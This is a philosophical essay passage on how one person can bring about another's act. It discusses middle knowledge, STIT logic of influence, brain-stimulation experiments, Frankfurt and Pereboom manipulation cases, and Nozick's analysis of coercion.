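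Craig also points out that people constantly rely on such conditionals when they make plans. This is true, but Adams can reply that "probably" is good enough for planning. It was enough of a reason for David to leave Keilah, and would have been enough for the Director to try a lower offer first. Adams admits to being less comfortable with another example. It seems certain, and not just probable, that if he had asked his butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher would have sold it to him. Adams thinks that either there was a minute chance of a refusal or the butcher's character would have causally determined him to sell, but he is not altogether happy with either answer.

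Later replies have not settled the dispute. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, grants that he has not shown that conditionals about free acts can be true, but thinks Adams has not shown that they can't be. Some defenders argue that truths about what people will freely do are no better grounded than these conditionals, and few people want to give up those truths. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, rejects the comparison. Adams's account of predictions suggests a reason to reject it, because a future act will at least take place. Sijuwade (2022), in *Middle Knowledge and the Grounding Objection*, appeals to David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so that what happens in them can make the conditionals true. But if Curley accepts the bribe in some of these worlds and refuses it in others, we still need to know which are closer to ours.

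Adams's objection is only a minor problem for using weak actualization to describe what the Director did. The Director made the offer and Curley accepted it, so his actual acceptance helps make the conditional true. The objection is much more serious for anyone who wants to be certain, before choosing a situation, what a free person will do in it. Adams's alternative also suggests a weaker definition for human influencers: the influencer causes a situation in which the target will probably act, and the target does act.

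### Seeing to it that someone else acts

Nuel Belnap and his colleagues created a logic of action called STIT, short for "seeing to it that". It describes only what people's choices guarantee and what they leave open, so it does not require any claims about what people would do.

STIT represents time as a branching tree. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete path through it. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the histories that pass through that moment into non-overlapping groups. By choosing, she narrows the future to one of these groups, but usually not to a single history. As *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) points out, one agent among several cannot settle the whole future by acting.

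An agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true on every history in the group she has chosen. By this definition, everyone sees to it that two and two make four, so logicians also use a stricter notion. An agent *deliberatively* sees to it that *p* if her choice guarantees *p* and *p* is not settled. *p* is settled if it is true on every history through the moment, whatever anyone chooses.

STIT also assumes that agents are independent. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) expresses this as the condition that any choice available to one agent shares at least one history with any choice available to another at the same moment. Suppose the Director is deciding whether to post a letter while Curley, in another building, is deciding whether to sign a permit. All four combinations of their choices must be possible.

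It follows that one agent cannot see to it that another deliberatively does something at the same moment. Suppose the Director's choice guarantees that Curley's choice guarantees *p*.

1. Call the group of histories that the Director has chosen K. On every history in K, Curley's choice guarantees *p*.
2. Take any history *h* through the moment, whether or not it is in K. It belongs to one of the choices available to Curley. Call that choice L.
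3. By independence, K and L have at least one history in common. Call it *g*.
4. Since *g* is in K, Curley's choice on *g* guarantees *p*. His choice on *g* is L, so *p* is true on every history in L.
5. Since *h* is in L, *p* is true on *h*.
6. But *h* could be any history through the moment, so *p* is true on all of them. It was settled already, whatever either man chose.

Curley deliberatively sees to it that *p* only if *p* is not settled, so the Director cannot have seen to it that Curley did so.

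But independence applies only to simultaneous choices, and a bribe comes before its acceptance. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, prove a similar result for successive choices. It relies on the rule that nobody can choose now between two histories that will only divide later. Suppose that the Director's offer guarantees that Curley will deliberatively accept at the next moment. His acceptance is deliberative only if he refuses on some history that passes through that moment. The histories on which he accepts and refuses have not yet divided when the Director makes his offer, so the Director's choice contains both. The offer therefore does not guarantee that Curley will accept, which contradicts the supposition.

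These results depend on how STIT defines action. Lorini and Sartor mention a weaker logic of "bringing it about", due to Ingmar Pörn, in which one agent can consistently bring it about that another brings something about. They prefer STIT because an outcome seems to be the result of someone's action only if it might not have happened without that action. If we accept this, nobody can guarantee another person's free act, much as Plantinga's God cannot strongly actualize one. Any definition of influence must then require less than a guarantee.

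### Influence through rational choice

In *A STIT logic for reasoning about social influence*, the journal version of their proposal, Lorini and Sartor (2016) extend STIT with operators that describe how one agent's choices affect the *rational* choices of another. A choice is rational in their sense if it accords with the agent's own preferences among her options, whether or not it is wise or moral.

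The 2014 version illustrates the idea with two people and an apple, a banana and a pear on a table. The second person likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. If the first person eats the apple, the second can still eat either remaining fruit, but only the banana fits her preferences. The first person has therefore influenced her to eat the banana.

In the general definition, *i* influences *j* to make *p* true if *i* sees to it that, at the next moment, if *j* chooses rationally, then *j* deliberatively sees to it that *p*. In symbols, with X for "at the next moment" and "rdstit" for "deliberatively sees to it, if choosing rationally":

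[*i* infl *j*] *p*  =  [*i* stit] X [*j* rdstit] *p*

This definition avoids the contradiction because the influencer guarantees only what will happen if the target chooses rationally. The tree still includes the histories on which she chooses irrationally.

We can apply it to Curley by giving his options values in thousands of dollars. Suppose that accepting a bribe costs him 10, because he may be caught, and that refusing is worth 0. An offer of 35 makes accepting worth 35 − 10 = 25. An offer of 5 makes it worth 5 − 10 = −5. If the Director chooses between these two offers, the tree has four histories:

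| Director's offer | Curley's reply | Value to Curley | Rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | accepts | 25 | yes |
| 35 | refuses | 0 | no |
| 5 | accepts | −5 | no |
| 5 | refuses | 0 | yes |

Curley can accept or refuse either offer. If the Director offers 35, his choice contains the first two histories. He does not see to it that Curley accepts, because Curley refuses on the second. But on both histories, Curley accepts if he chooses rationally, and he could have refused, so the Director influences him to accept. If the Director offers 5, the rational reply is to refuse, so the Director does not influence him to accept.

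With these numbers, any offer above 10 makes accepting the only rational reply, so 20 would have been enough, since accepting it would be worth 10 to Curley. At exactly 10 both replies are rational, and the Director influences Curley to do neither. Adams could accept this, because it concerns which reply accords with Curley's preferences, and those exist whether or not anyone makes the offer. But it does not establish whether Curley would in fact have accepted 20, which is the question that kept the Director awake. The numbers also come from outside the logic, which, as Lorini and Sartor acknowledge, labels some choices rational but does not yet derive the labels from preferences over outcomes.

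The definition has the odd consequence that the Director influences Curley to accept an offer of 35 even if Curley irrationally refuses it. This is because the definition only concerns what Curley does if he chooses rationally. It therefore describes giving someone a decisive incentive. To define successful influence, we would have to add that the target did choose rationally.

The offer of 5 produces another odd result. The rational reply is to refuse, so the Director influences Curley to refuse by making the offer. Lorini and Sartor also define a stronger kind of influence, which requires that some different earlier action, by anyone, would have changed the result of the target's rational choice. This excludes acts that the target was going to perform anyway. But the Director could have offered 35, which it would have been rational to accept, so even in the stronger sense the Director influences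 Curley to refuse by offering 5. It would be more natural to compare the offer of 5 with no offer at all, in which case Curley would have gone on opposing the road.

Someone can also weakly actualize an act without rationally influencing the agent to do it. Suppose a man has decided to give up smoking and, all things considered, prefers not to smoke. A friend holds out a packet, and he takes a cigarette from weakness of will. If it was true that he would take one if she held out the packet, the friend weakly actualized his smoking. But she did not influence him to smoke in Lorini and Sartor's sense, because taking the cigarette went against his preferences.

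### The same numbers for a threat and an argument

Neither definition limits how much control an influencer may have. According to Adams, the Jesuit theologian Francisco Suárez held that for any good act a free creature could perform, God could supply some incentive or help to which the creature would freely respond by performing it. Such a God could plan every choice in someone's life without ever causing her to choose. Some critics doubt that this leaves people free in any sense worth having. Bergmann's *Modest Molinism* defends middle knowledge against an argument by Dean Zimmerman, part of which Bergmann calls the "Extreme Manipulation Objection".

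The definitions also fail to separate a bribe from a threat. Suppose that instead of offering a bribe, the Director threatens to publish some embarrassing letters unless Curley drops his opposition. Refusing is then worth −35 to Curley, and giving in is still worth −10 because of the risk. Giving in is better by 25, as it was with the bribe. Curley can still refuse, so the Director influences him in Lorini and Sartor's sense. If it is true that Curley would give in, the Director also weakly actualizes his giving in. Even on Plantinga's demanding definition of freedom, Curley acts freely, since the threat does not determine what he does. Whether the threat coerces him depends on something that neither definition mentions, such as what he was entitled to expect from the Director.

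An argument can produce the same numbers as the bribe. Suppose the Director shows Curley honest evidence that the new road will win him votes worth 35 to him, and that openly changing his position carries a risk worth 10. Changing his position is then worth 25 and refusing is worth 0. The numbers are the same whether the Director paid the 35 or only pointed it out. They would also be the same if the Director had invented the evidence and Curley had believed him.

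Lorini and Sartor intend their definition to cover rewards, sanctions, threats and bribes. They suggest combining it with a logic of obligation to separate permissible from impermissible ways of influencing people. In *Influence and Responsibility* (2015) they use the notion of influence to define responsibility for wrongs that one leads another person to commit, similar to the liability of an accomplice. This is useful for deciding whom to blame, but it would not separate the threat from the bribe, because the law forbids a Director of Highways both to blackmail the mayor and to pay him.

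## Stimulated and controlled brains: acts produced from inside

The Director of Highways changed what Curley's options were worth to him without changing Curley himself. Someone with access to Curley's brain could instead act on him directly, by making his hand sign the permit, making him want to sign it, or making him reason his way to signing it. Surgeons have moved patients' limbs and induced wishes in patients by passing a current through the brain. No one has produced a whole decision this way, but philosophers have imagined neuroscientists who can. They have argued about these cases at length because a person under such control can seem to pass every ordinary test for acting freely.

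### A movement without a wish, a wish without a reason

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy while they were conscious. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes how he exposed the brain under local anaesthetic and touched it in different places with an electrode to find the spot that produced the patient's aura, the sensation that warns of a seizure. He also stimulated many healthy areas during the search. When the current moved a patient's hand, the patient disowned the movement and attributed it to Penfield. Penfield later wrote about the brain and the will in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975).

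A voluntary act has to begin in something like the person's choice, not merely somewhere in his body. Aristotle thought the captain's act was closer to the voluntary partly because the movement of his limbs began in him. But the movement of the patient's hand also begins in him, in his brain, and he is no more its author than the man carried by the wind.

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, produced the wish to move and the movement separately in seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Electrically stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left inferior parietal cortex gave them the intention to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had made the movements,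 although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which lies farther forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* describes two patients whose brains were electrically stimulated. A 76-year-old man, asked whether he had moved, said no, but that he had felt a desire to roll his tongue. A 42-year-old man exclaimed after a stronger pulse that his hand had moved. The article also reports Desmurget's suggestion that the stronger current reached areas that simulate how a movement should unfold if the person carries out his intention. According to Discover's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, patients used words like "will" and "desire" without prompting. That article contrasts these wishes with the irrepressible urges that Itzhak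 Fried had earlier produced by stimulating the supplementary motor area, in the frontal part of the brain.

The study had only seven patients, all of whom needed brain surgery. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that one of them had a tumour near the stimulated site, which may have reorganised the surrounding cortex. It also notes that Desmurget's team applied the current for four seconds at a time, far longer than the half-second bursts that produced sensations of movement in its own magnetic stimulation experiments.

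In *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation* (2013), Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, in two people with epilepsy. Both patients came to expect an imminent challenge and felt determined to overcome it, which is a more elaborate state than a wish to move. Their hearts beat faster, and they had sensations in the chest and neck. According to HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?*, current only five millimetres away produced none of these effects, nor did telling the patients that the current was on when it was off. The neurologist William Seeley, who was not involved in the study, told Quanta Magazine (*Inside the Brain's Salience Network, the Will to Press On*, 2013) that the patients had a sense of "the need to act, the need to endure".

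Larger studies have since explored the same part of the brain. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (2026) reports stimulating 660 sites in 63 people, with currents that averaged 5 milliamperes and lasted about two and a half seconds. In *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex* (2026), the most common responses to stimulation of the cingulate cortex were bodily sensations such as numbness, tingling shocks and itching. Parvizi's two patients therefore show that a current can produce a feeling of determination, but not that this is the usual result.

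The premotor patients' movements were not acts. The patients did not wish to move, and no reason for keeping still could have made a difference while the current was on. The man who wanted to roll his tongue had no reason to roll it beyond the wish itself. He kept his tongue still, so the surgeon had not got him to do anything. If he had rolled it, he would have been like someone who scratches because a friend has tickled him with a feather. The friend causes the itch, but the person tickled decides whether to scratch. Someone who could not have resisted the urge, whatever the reasons, would instead resemble a person whose phobia keeps her out of lifts.

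The feeling of determination is closer to having a reason. If a challenge is coming, it makes sense to prepare for it. But the current produced the expectation of a challenge when there was none, so the patients were in roughly the position Ben would have been in if Anna had lied about the trains. Ben, though, could have asked Anna how she knew or looked at the departure board, whereas the patients had been given no testimony to check.

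Desmurget's patients also sincerely reported moving when they had not, and not moving when they had. Such reports are therefore weak evidence about whether a person acted. The British Psychological Society quotes the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard as saying that the next question is how urges from frontal areas differ from those from parietal areas. Whatever the answer, even if a current can make someone want to lick his lips, he may usually want to lick them because they are dry, so the stimulation doesn't show that wishes never respond to reasons.

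### The intervener who never acts

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) imagined someone who could control another person's decision but never needs to. He was attacking the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it. He thought the principle seems true because circumstances that make an act unavoidable usually also lead the person to perform it, as hypnosis does. But he saw that circumstances could do the first without the second. Frankfurt describes circumstances that lead someone to act as "bringing it about" that the person acts, whether or not they work through free choice.

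Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones has decided to do something for reasons of his own, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts because of his earlier decision, not the threat. Frankfurt holds that Jones is just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. One might object that Jones could still have done otherwise, by defying the threat and taking the penalty.

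To avoid this objection, Frankfurt introduces Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will ensure that Jones decides and acts as Black wishes, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt lets readers choose whichever method they think would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible even though he could not have avoided the act.

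Black has to know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other. Incompatibilists can object, since they think that nobody acts freely if earlier events determine what he does. If the twitch or its absence guarantees the decision, the decision seems to be determined, and they will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it does not guarantee the decision, Jones might still surprise Black, and then he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt answers that any plausible view allows a decision to have earlier phases that affect the later ones, and that earlier events need not determine those first phases. This reply works only if incompatibilists accept that the first phases can settle the decision without being part of it.

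Having the power to ensure that someone acts is different from getting him to act, whether or not Frankfurt's conclusion is right. Black did not cause Jones's act, even in the broad sense, because everything would have happened in the same way without him. Yet no other act was possible for Jones. So the answer to the fourth of the earlier questions, about what alternatives were left, can be "none" even when nobody has influenced the person.

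In *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues), John Martin Fischer bases a theory of responsibility on this kind of case. He distinguishes *regulative control*, which requires genuine access to alternatives, from *guidance control*, which does not. A person has guidance control over his behaviour if it comes from his own mechanism and that mechanism responds appropriately to reasons. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean only the process that leads to the behaviour.

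Fischer refers to the mechanism that produced the act because a simpler test, whether the person would have acted differently given sufficient reason, fails when someone like Black is ready to intervene. Suppose Black wants Jones to sell his house, and Jones sells it because he has a good offer. If the offer had been poor, Black would have intervened and Jones would have sold anyway, so Jones fails the simpler test. But Jones actually sold through ordinary deliberation, and without interference that process would have led him to keep the house if the offer had been poor. Black's intervention would have replaced it with another process. Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the theory together, do not require perfect responsiveness, since people often see a good reason to do something and fail to do it. They require a process through which the person recognises reasons in an intelligible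 pattern, including some moral reasons, and would act on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise.

This test separates the premotor patients from Jones, which seems right. It is less clear how to classify someone whose deliberation responds to reasons because another person set it up that way.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument uses this difficulty. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) and De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* both describe the argument. In each of the four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and factors beyond his control make his decision to kill her inevitable.

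- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by remote control. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her if they had left him alone.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason egoistically much of the time. They do not control him directly.
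- **Case 3.** Plum's home and community trained him so rigorously that he reasons in this way.
- **Case 4.** Plum is an ordinary human being in a world where determinism is true, and he reasons in the same way.

Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets four conditions that different compatibilists have proposed for free action. His act flows from desires that belong to his character, and nothing constrains it. He wants to be moved by those desires. His deliberation responds to reasons. He can also understand moral reasons and regulate his conduct by them. Nobody threatens Plum, and he does not act against his will, so if the neuroscientists took away his freedom in Case 1, they did it without coercing him.

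The argument runs as follows:

1. In Case 1, Plum is not free and not morally responsible for killing White.
2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2, between Case 2 and Case 3, or between Case 3 and Case 4 can explain why Plum would lack responsibility in one case and have it in the next.
3. So Plum is not free and not morally responsible in Case 4.

Case 4 describes any ordinary person in a deterministic world, so if the argument is sound, compatibilism is false. Pereboom denies that it matters whether other people are in control. He argues that Plum would still not be responsible if a machine that had arisen by chance had affected him as the neuroscientists did. According to Pereboom, the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

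### Accepting that Plum is responsible

Philosophers call denying step 1 a *hard-line* reply. Frankfurt's view commits him to this reply, since he holds that how freely someone acts does not depend on where the conditions that led to his choice came from. On this view, if Plum's mental states meet the conditions for acting freely when he acts, it makes no difference that someone produced them by pressing a button.

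Michael McKenna defends a more cautious version. He points out that if no relevant difference separates the cases, one can also reason from Case 4 back to Case 1. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, so she should suspend judgment. By Pereboom's own second step, she should then also suspend judgment about Case 1. This reasoning is logically as good as Pereboom's. But most people's conviction that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 is stronger than their open-mindedness about ordinary people under determinism, and an argument should start from what one is surest of.

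McKenna therefore tries to make Case 1 look less strange. New parents and religious converts sometimes report radical changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and people still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. The comparison is helpful but imperfect. A new parent has a child who gives her reasons to care about different things, and a convert has usually read or heard something, but Plum is given nothing to consider when the button is pressed.

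De Marco and Cyr describe several attempts to explain away the verdict that Plum is not responsible. One is that people may excuse Plum by mistake because they are focused on blaming the neuroscientists. We can test this with a case that has no culprit. Natalie, a gentle woman, goes to sleep during a strange electromagnetic storm that changes her values, and the next day she thinks it over and kills her neighbour. If she is not responsible, it can't be because someone else deserves the blame. Other philosophers make the hard line easier to accept by saying that Plum is responsible, but less so than an ordinary murderer. Montminy and Tinney, for example, argue that doing the right thing is harder for him, since he would have refrained from killing in relatively few situations close to his own. This is plausible, but it explains only why we should blame Plum less, and many people do not want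 to blame him at all.

### Looking for a difference

A *soft-line* reply denies step 2 by finding a relevant difference between the cases. One natural candidate is that the neuroscientists in Case 1 bypassed Plum's own capacities for forming and revising his values. Alfred Mele's story of Sally is a more vivid example. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists erases her values overnight and implants those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing. Chuck was once ambivalent about cruelty and deliberately trained himself out of his scruples. When Sally wakes up, she is surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour. She thinks it over, finds that killing him fits her values, and does it. Chuck and Sally may respond to reasons equally well when they kill, but only Chuck helped make himself a killer.

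If this is why Sally is not responsible, determinism may be irrelevant. De Marco and Cyr discuss a variant in which a woman undergoes the same treatment, but three outcomes remain possible until the last moment: she kills one neighbour, kills his twin or falls unconscious. By chance, she kills the first neighbour. She seems no more responsible than Sally, though nothing determined her choice. This counts against Pereboom's explanation of Case 1, which appeals to determinism.

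Buckareff instead thinks the difference is that Plum, besides being unfree, does not perform an intentional act of deciding in Case 1, because the process that produces his intention to kill runs through the neuroscientists in a way that makes it deviant.

Deviant causal chains have troubled the theory that reasons cause acts ever since Davidson accepted it. In one example, Jimmy is so excited by the thought of a dollar that his ears twitch. In Davidson's own example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. He has not let the man go intentionally, because his desire and belief loosened his grip only by making him nervous, and trembling hands do not respond to reasons. Even if the other man had called out at that moment that he had found a foothold,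 the climber's hands would have opened.

Christopher Peacocke described a case in which the causal chain goes astray through another person, rather than inside the agent as in Davidson's climber example. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides, on this occasion, to produce just the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's arm goes up as he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist chose to make it go up. John Bishop calls a causal chain *heteromesial* if it runs from one person's intention through the intentional acts of a second person. He thought that in a case like Peacocke's the first person does not act, since how his body moves is up to the second. This holds even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of doing what the man intends.

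Buckareff argues that Case 1 has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists, who know this, intervene in his brain so that he decides the way they want. On Buckareff's theory, an exercise of agency must begin with an intention that the agent himself forms in response to reasons, and the agent must guide the process until he has carried that intention out. Plum meets the first condition, since he formed the intention to decide, but he fails the second because the neuroscientists guide his deliberation to its end. He would fail it even if the button only made his decision likely, because they would still be guiding the process. In Case 4 nobody else guides Plum's deliberation. Determinism means that each stage makes the next inevitable, but the stages are still his own responses to his reasons.

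Buckareff considers the objection that the neuroscientists do not intend what Plum intends, since Plum wants to settle a question and they want him to settle it in favour of murder. He replies that the intentions need not match. If Maria intends to give money to Oxfam and a neuroscientist intervenes to ensure that she gives to some famine charity or other, the causal chain is still deviant. He also allows that agency can survive when the chain passes through something foreign, depending on whose goals the intervention serves. A reliable implant that replaces damaged tissue and lets Plum make decisions would be part of Plum, and helpers who had pledged to carry out whatever he wanted would be like the implant.

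Pereboom acknowledges that outside influences often leave agency intact. For example, hearing that the home team has lost can make someone reason more selfishly for a while. Buckareff answers that the disappointed fan is responding to a feature of his surroundings, and that nobody has intervened intending and knowing that he will reach a particular decision. Only the first half of this answer is persuasive. A rival might tell the fan the score because she knows it will make him turn down a request for a loan. She would intend his decision and know that it would follow, yet he would still be deciding for himself. So another person's intention and foresight aren't enough to make a causal chain deviant. It must also matter that the neuroscientists work on Plum's brain directly, without giving him anything to respond to.

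Peacocke's case and Pereboom's also differ in timing. Peacocke's neurophysiologist steps in after the man has formed an intention to move but before his body moves. Pereboom's neuroscientists press the button before Plum starts to reason. They then leave him alone, and his reasons lead to his decision without anyone else's choice intervening. Buckareff can say that the chain from Plum's earlier intention to make up his mind does pass through the neuroscientists. But the timing still makes it harder to believe that Plum never decides. He weighs his interests, works out a plan and would drop it if he learned that White's house was full of police. A person who can do all that seems to be acting, even if he is not free.

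Suppose lightning, like the storm that changed Natalie, had exactly the same effect on Plum's brain as the button. Buckareff's reason for denying that Plum decides would no longer apply, because no second agent is involved and lightning does not carry out a designer's plan. Yet Plum's thoughts would be the same in every detail, which makes Buckareff's view look even stranger. It seems more plausible that Plum decides to kill White in both cases, but does not decide freely in either. If so, the neuroscientists have caused him to act in the narrow sense, much as A causes the frogmarched man to walk.

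### Thirty years in advance

Buckareff limits his argument to Case 1 and concedes that Pereboom could restart from Case 2. This illustrates what De Marco and Cyr describe as the main worry about soft-line replies, which is that whatever condition a compatibilist says the victim fails to meet, an opponent can invent a new victim who meets it.

Mele's goddess Diana is the best-known invention of this kind. She lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its complete state at a certain moment. She wants a particular event to occur thirty years later, so she assembles a zygote in a woman named Mary, choosing its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. By then Ernie is a sane and exceptionally self-controlled adult. He deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act would be best, and performs it, as Diana planned. She has not intervened since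 before he was born. She resembles the God of the Jesuit theologians, except that she works out what people will do from the laws of nature.

When Diana did her work, Ernie had no capacities for anyone to bypass. Nobody erased an earlier set of values in him, as the psychologists did in Sally, and no second agent intervened between his reasons and his decision. If he is still not responsible, it is hard to see how anyone in a deterministic world could be, since everyone begins as a zygote whose constitution they did not choose.

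Some compatibilists still argue that Ernie differs from ordinary people because he is carrying out Diana's plan, whereas they are not carrying out anyone's. Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, replies in effect that this gives the plan too much importance. He imagines that an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie specifically intending that he will perform a certain act thirty years later. Their intention seems irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for the act. Unlike John and Mary, Diana is certain that her plan will work. But her certainty comes from what she knows about the universe, and Ernie would have deliberated in the same way if she had put the same atoms together by accident.

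A compatibilist can therefore reasonably take the soft line about Plum in Case 1 and Sally, and the hard line about Ernie. De Marco and Cyr note that defenders of soft-line replies often combine the two. The weak point of this position is Case 2, where programmers gave Plum his selfish character from the start. They overrode no earlier character, so the compatibilist has to treat him like Ernie, and one may ask why a man should be excused for values that replaced better ones but not for the only values he ever had. A possible answer is that Plum in Case 2 has had a lifetime to notice the effects of his selfishness and do something about it, while in Case 1 he had only the time it takes to plan a murder after the button was pressed. The difference between the two cases would then be one of degree, and it would disappear if the programmers in Case 2 had created Plum as an adult on the afternoon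 of the murder.

If compatibilists are right about ordinary people, Diana brought it about that Ernie acted, but she did so through thirty years of his own choices, and he was as free as anyone else. If incompatibilists are right, Ernie was not free, but he would not have been free without her either.

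## The gunman and the millionaire: threats, offers and coercion

Unlike the neuroscientists who turn Plum into a murderer without ever threatening him, a gunman who says "your money or your life" threatens his victim and does not interfere with her brain. She compares losing her purse with losing her life, and hands over the purse. If she had noticed that the gun was plastic, she might have walked on. Because she chooses to hand over the purse and her choice responds to reasons, the gunman brings it about that she does so, just as Anna brought it about that Ben took the bus. Yet this is the standard example of coercion. Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, assumes that everyone would agree that the gunman uses coercion, and notes that most recent work on the subject has analysed cases like this one.

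### Does the victim act freely?

One response is that she does. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that fear and liberty are consistent, and gave the old example of throwing cargo into the sea for fear that the ship will sink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he also thought that a promise made to save one's life is binding unless the sovereign forbids it. Thomas Aquinas had similarly held that a man who acts because others threaten violence acts voluntarily, though a man they drag along does not move voluntarily.

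Dretske agrees with Hobbes that people who act under threat act freely, but not that they act voluntarily. In a note to his paper on Jimmy's ears, he says that they act deliberately and purposefully, and that what they do is metaphysically as free as everyday rational action. He doesn't defend this claim, but it is easy to see why he makes it. The victim wants to live and believes that handing over her purse will save her, and this desire and belief lead to her act in the same way that Jimmy's led him to wiggle his ears. Dretske nevertheless calls the act involuntary, and attributes this to the moral dimensions of our concept of freedom.

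Hart and Honoré give the other response in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They are the source of the principle that we do not trace a result back past a fully voluntary act, but they regard an act done to escape a serious threat as less than fully voluntary. If a gunman makes a cashier open the safe, we can therefore trace the loss past the cashier to the gunman.

These responses are compatible, because Dretske is describing how the act comes about, while Hart and Honoré are deciding to whom to attribute the loss. The cashier chose, and different reasons would have changed her choice, but the gunman had taken away any acceptable alternative. If free choice requires only that a person can deliberate and act on the result, he coerced her without causing her act in the narrow sense. If it also requires an acceptable alternative, he did cause her act in the narrow sense, but not in the way that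 the neuroscientists caused Plum's.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant claims that other people can compel me to do things that serve as means to an end, but can never make me have an end. The gunman's threat can get him the purse, but it can't make his victim adopt the goal of enriching him. Her goal is to stay alive. Kant similarly thought that people can obey the law from duty or from fear of punishment, and that coercion can only provide the second motive.

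Kant's claim is plausible, but it does not distinguish threats from offers, since Jimmy need not care whether the man with the dollar is entertained. It also allows for slower kinds of influence. Aquinas thought that people whom the law restrains by force and fear may get used to behaving well and eventually become virtuous. They would then have adopted the end themselves, as Kant requires, but the threats would have helped bring this about.

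### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) began the modern debate. Nozick started from Hart and Honoré's analysis and revised it wherever he found a case that it got wrong. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on the article, sets out the resulting conditions. In the robbery, P is the gunman, Q is his victim, and A is keeping the purse. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

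1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that he is threatening this.
2. The threatened consequence makes A a substantially less attractive option for Q.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on this consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has threatened her.
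7. Q would be worse off if she did A and the consequence followed.

Condition 6 excludes a case in which someone shouts "One more step and you are dead!" and the hearer stops because she sees a loose rock overhead and takes the shout for a friendly warning. Condition 5 excludes an example from Kiener's *Coercion*, in which the victim thinks the gun is a fake but hands over the money because she pities the robber. Condition 7 excludes Nozick's example of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. You may stop talking because there would be no point in going on, but you would not suffer by continuing.

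Condition 4 implies that a threat that fails is not coercion. Most philosophers accept this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the victim's mood. Those interested in what the coercer does, rather than in whether the victim is responsible for giving in, have less reason to keep this condition.

Condition 3 separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells his workers that he will close the factory if they vote for a union. If he would rather stay in business and commits himself to closing only to influence the vote, he is threatening them. If he would close anyway, because he does not want to run a unionised factory, and tells them only so that they know, he is warning them. The hard case is an employer who really would close but announces it to influence the vote. Nozick is inclined to call this a warning, because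 the employer's reason for deciding to close was not to make voting for the union worse for the workers. On this view, the employer is like Anna when she gives her news about the trains, because the reason he uses exists independently of his wish to influence anyone.

Nozick distinguishes coercion from a loss of freedom. If a man is about to rob a bank and does not know that he would certainly be caught and punished, Nozick counts him as unfree to rob it, although nobody is coercing him. Conversely, a bluffer may coerce someone who was free to ignore the threat because the bluffer could not carry it out.

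### Worse off than what?

These conditions rely on the notion of a threat, but the words of a proposal do not always show whether it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a pharmaceutical company could also say "your money or your life" and be making a life-saving offer. Threats and offers have the same logical form: P will bring about C if and only if Q does A. To tell them apart, philosophers compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a *baseline*, which is roughly how things would have gone without the proposal. The gunman will shoot his victim if she keeps her purse, and people who keep their purses do not normally get shot, so he is threatening her. A travel agent's customer gets no holiday if she does not pay, but people do not normally get free holidays, so the agent is only making an offer.

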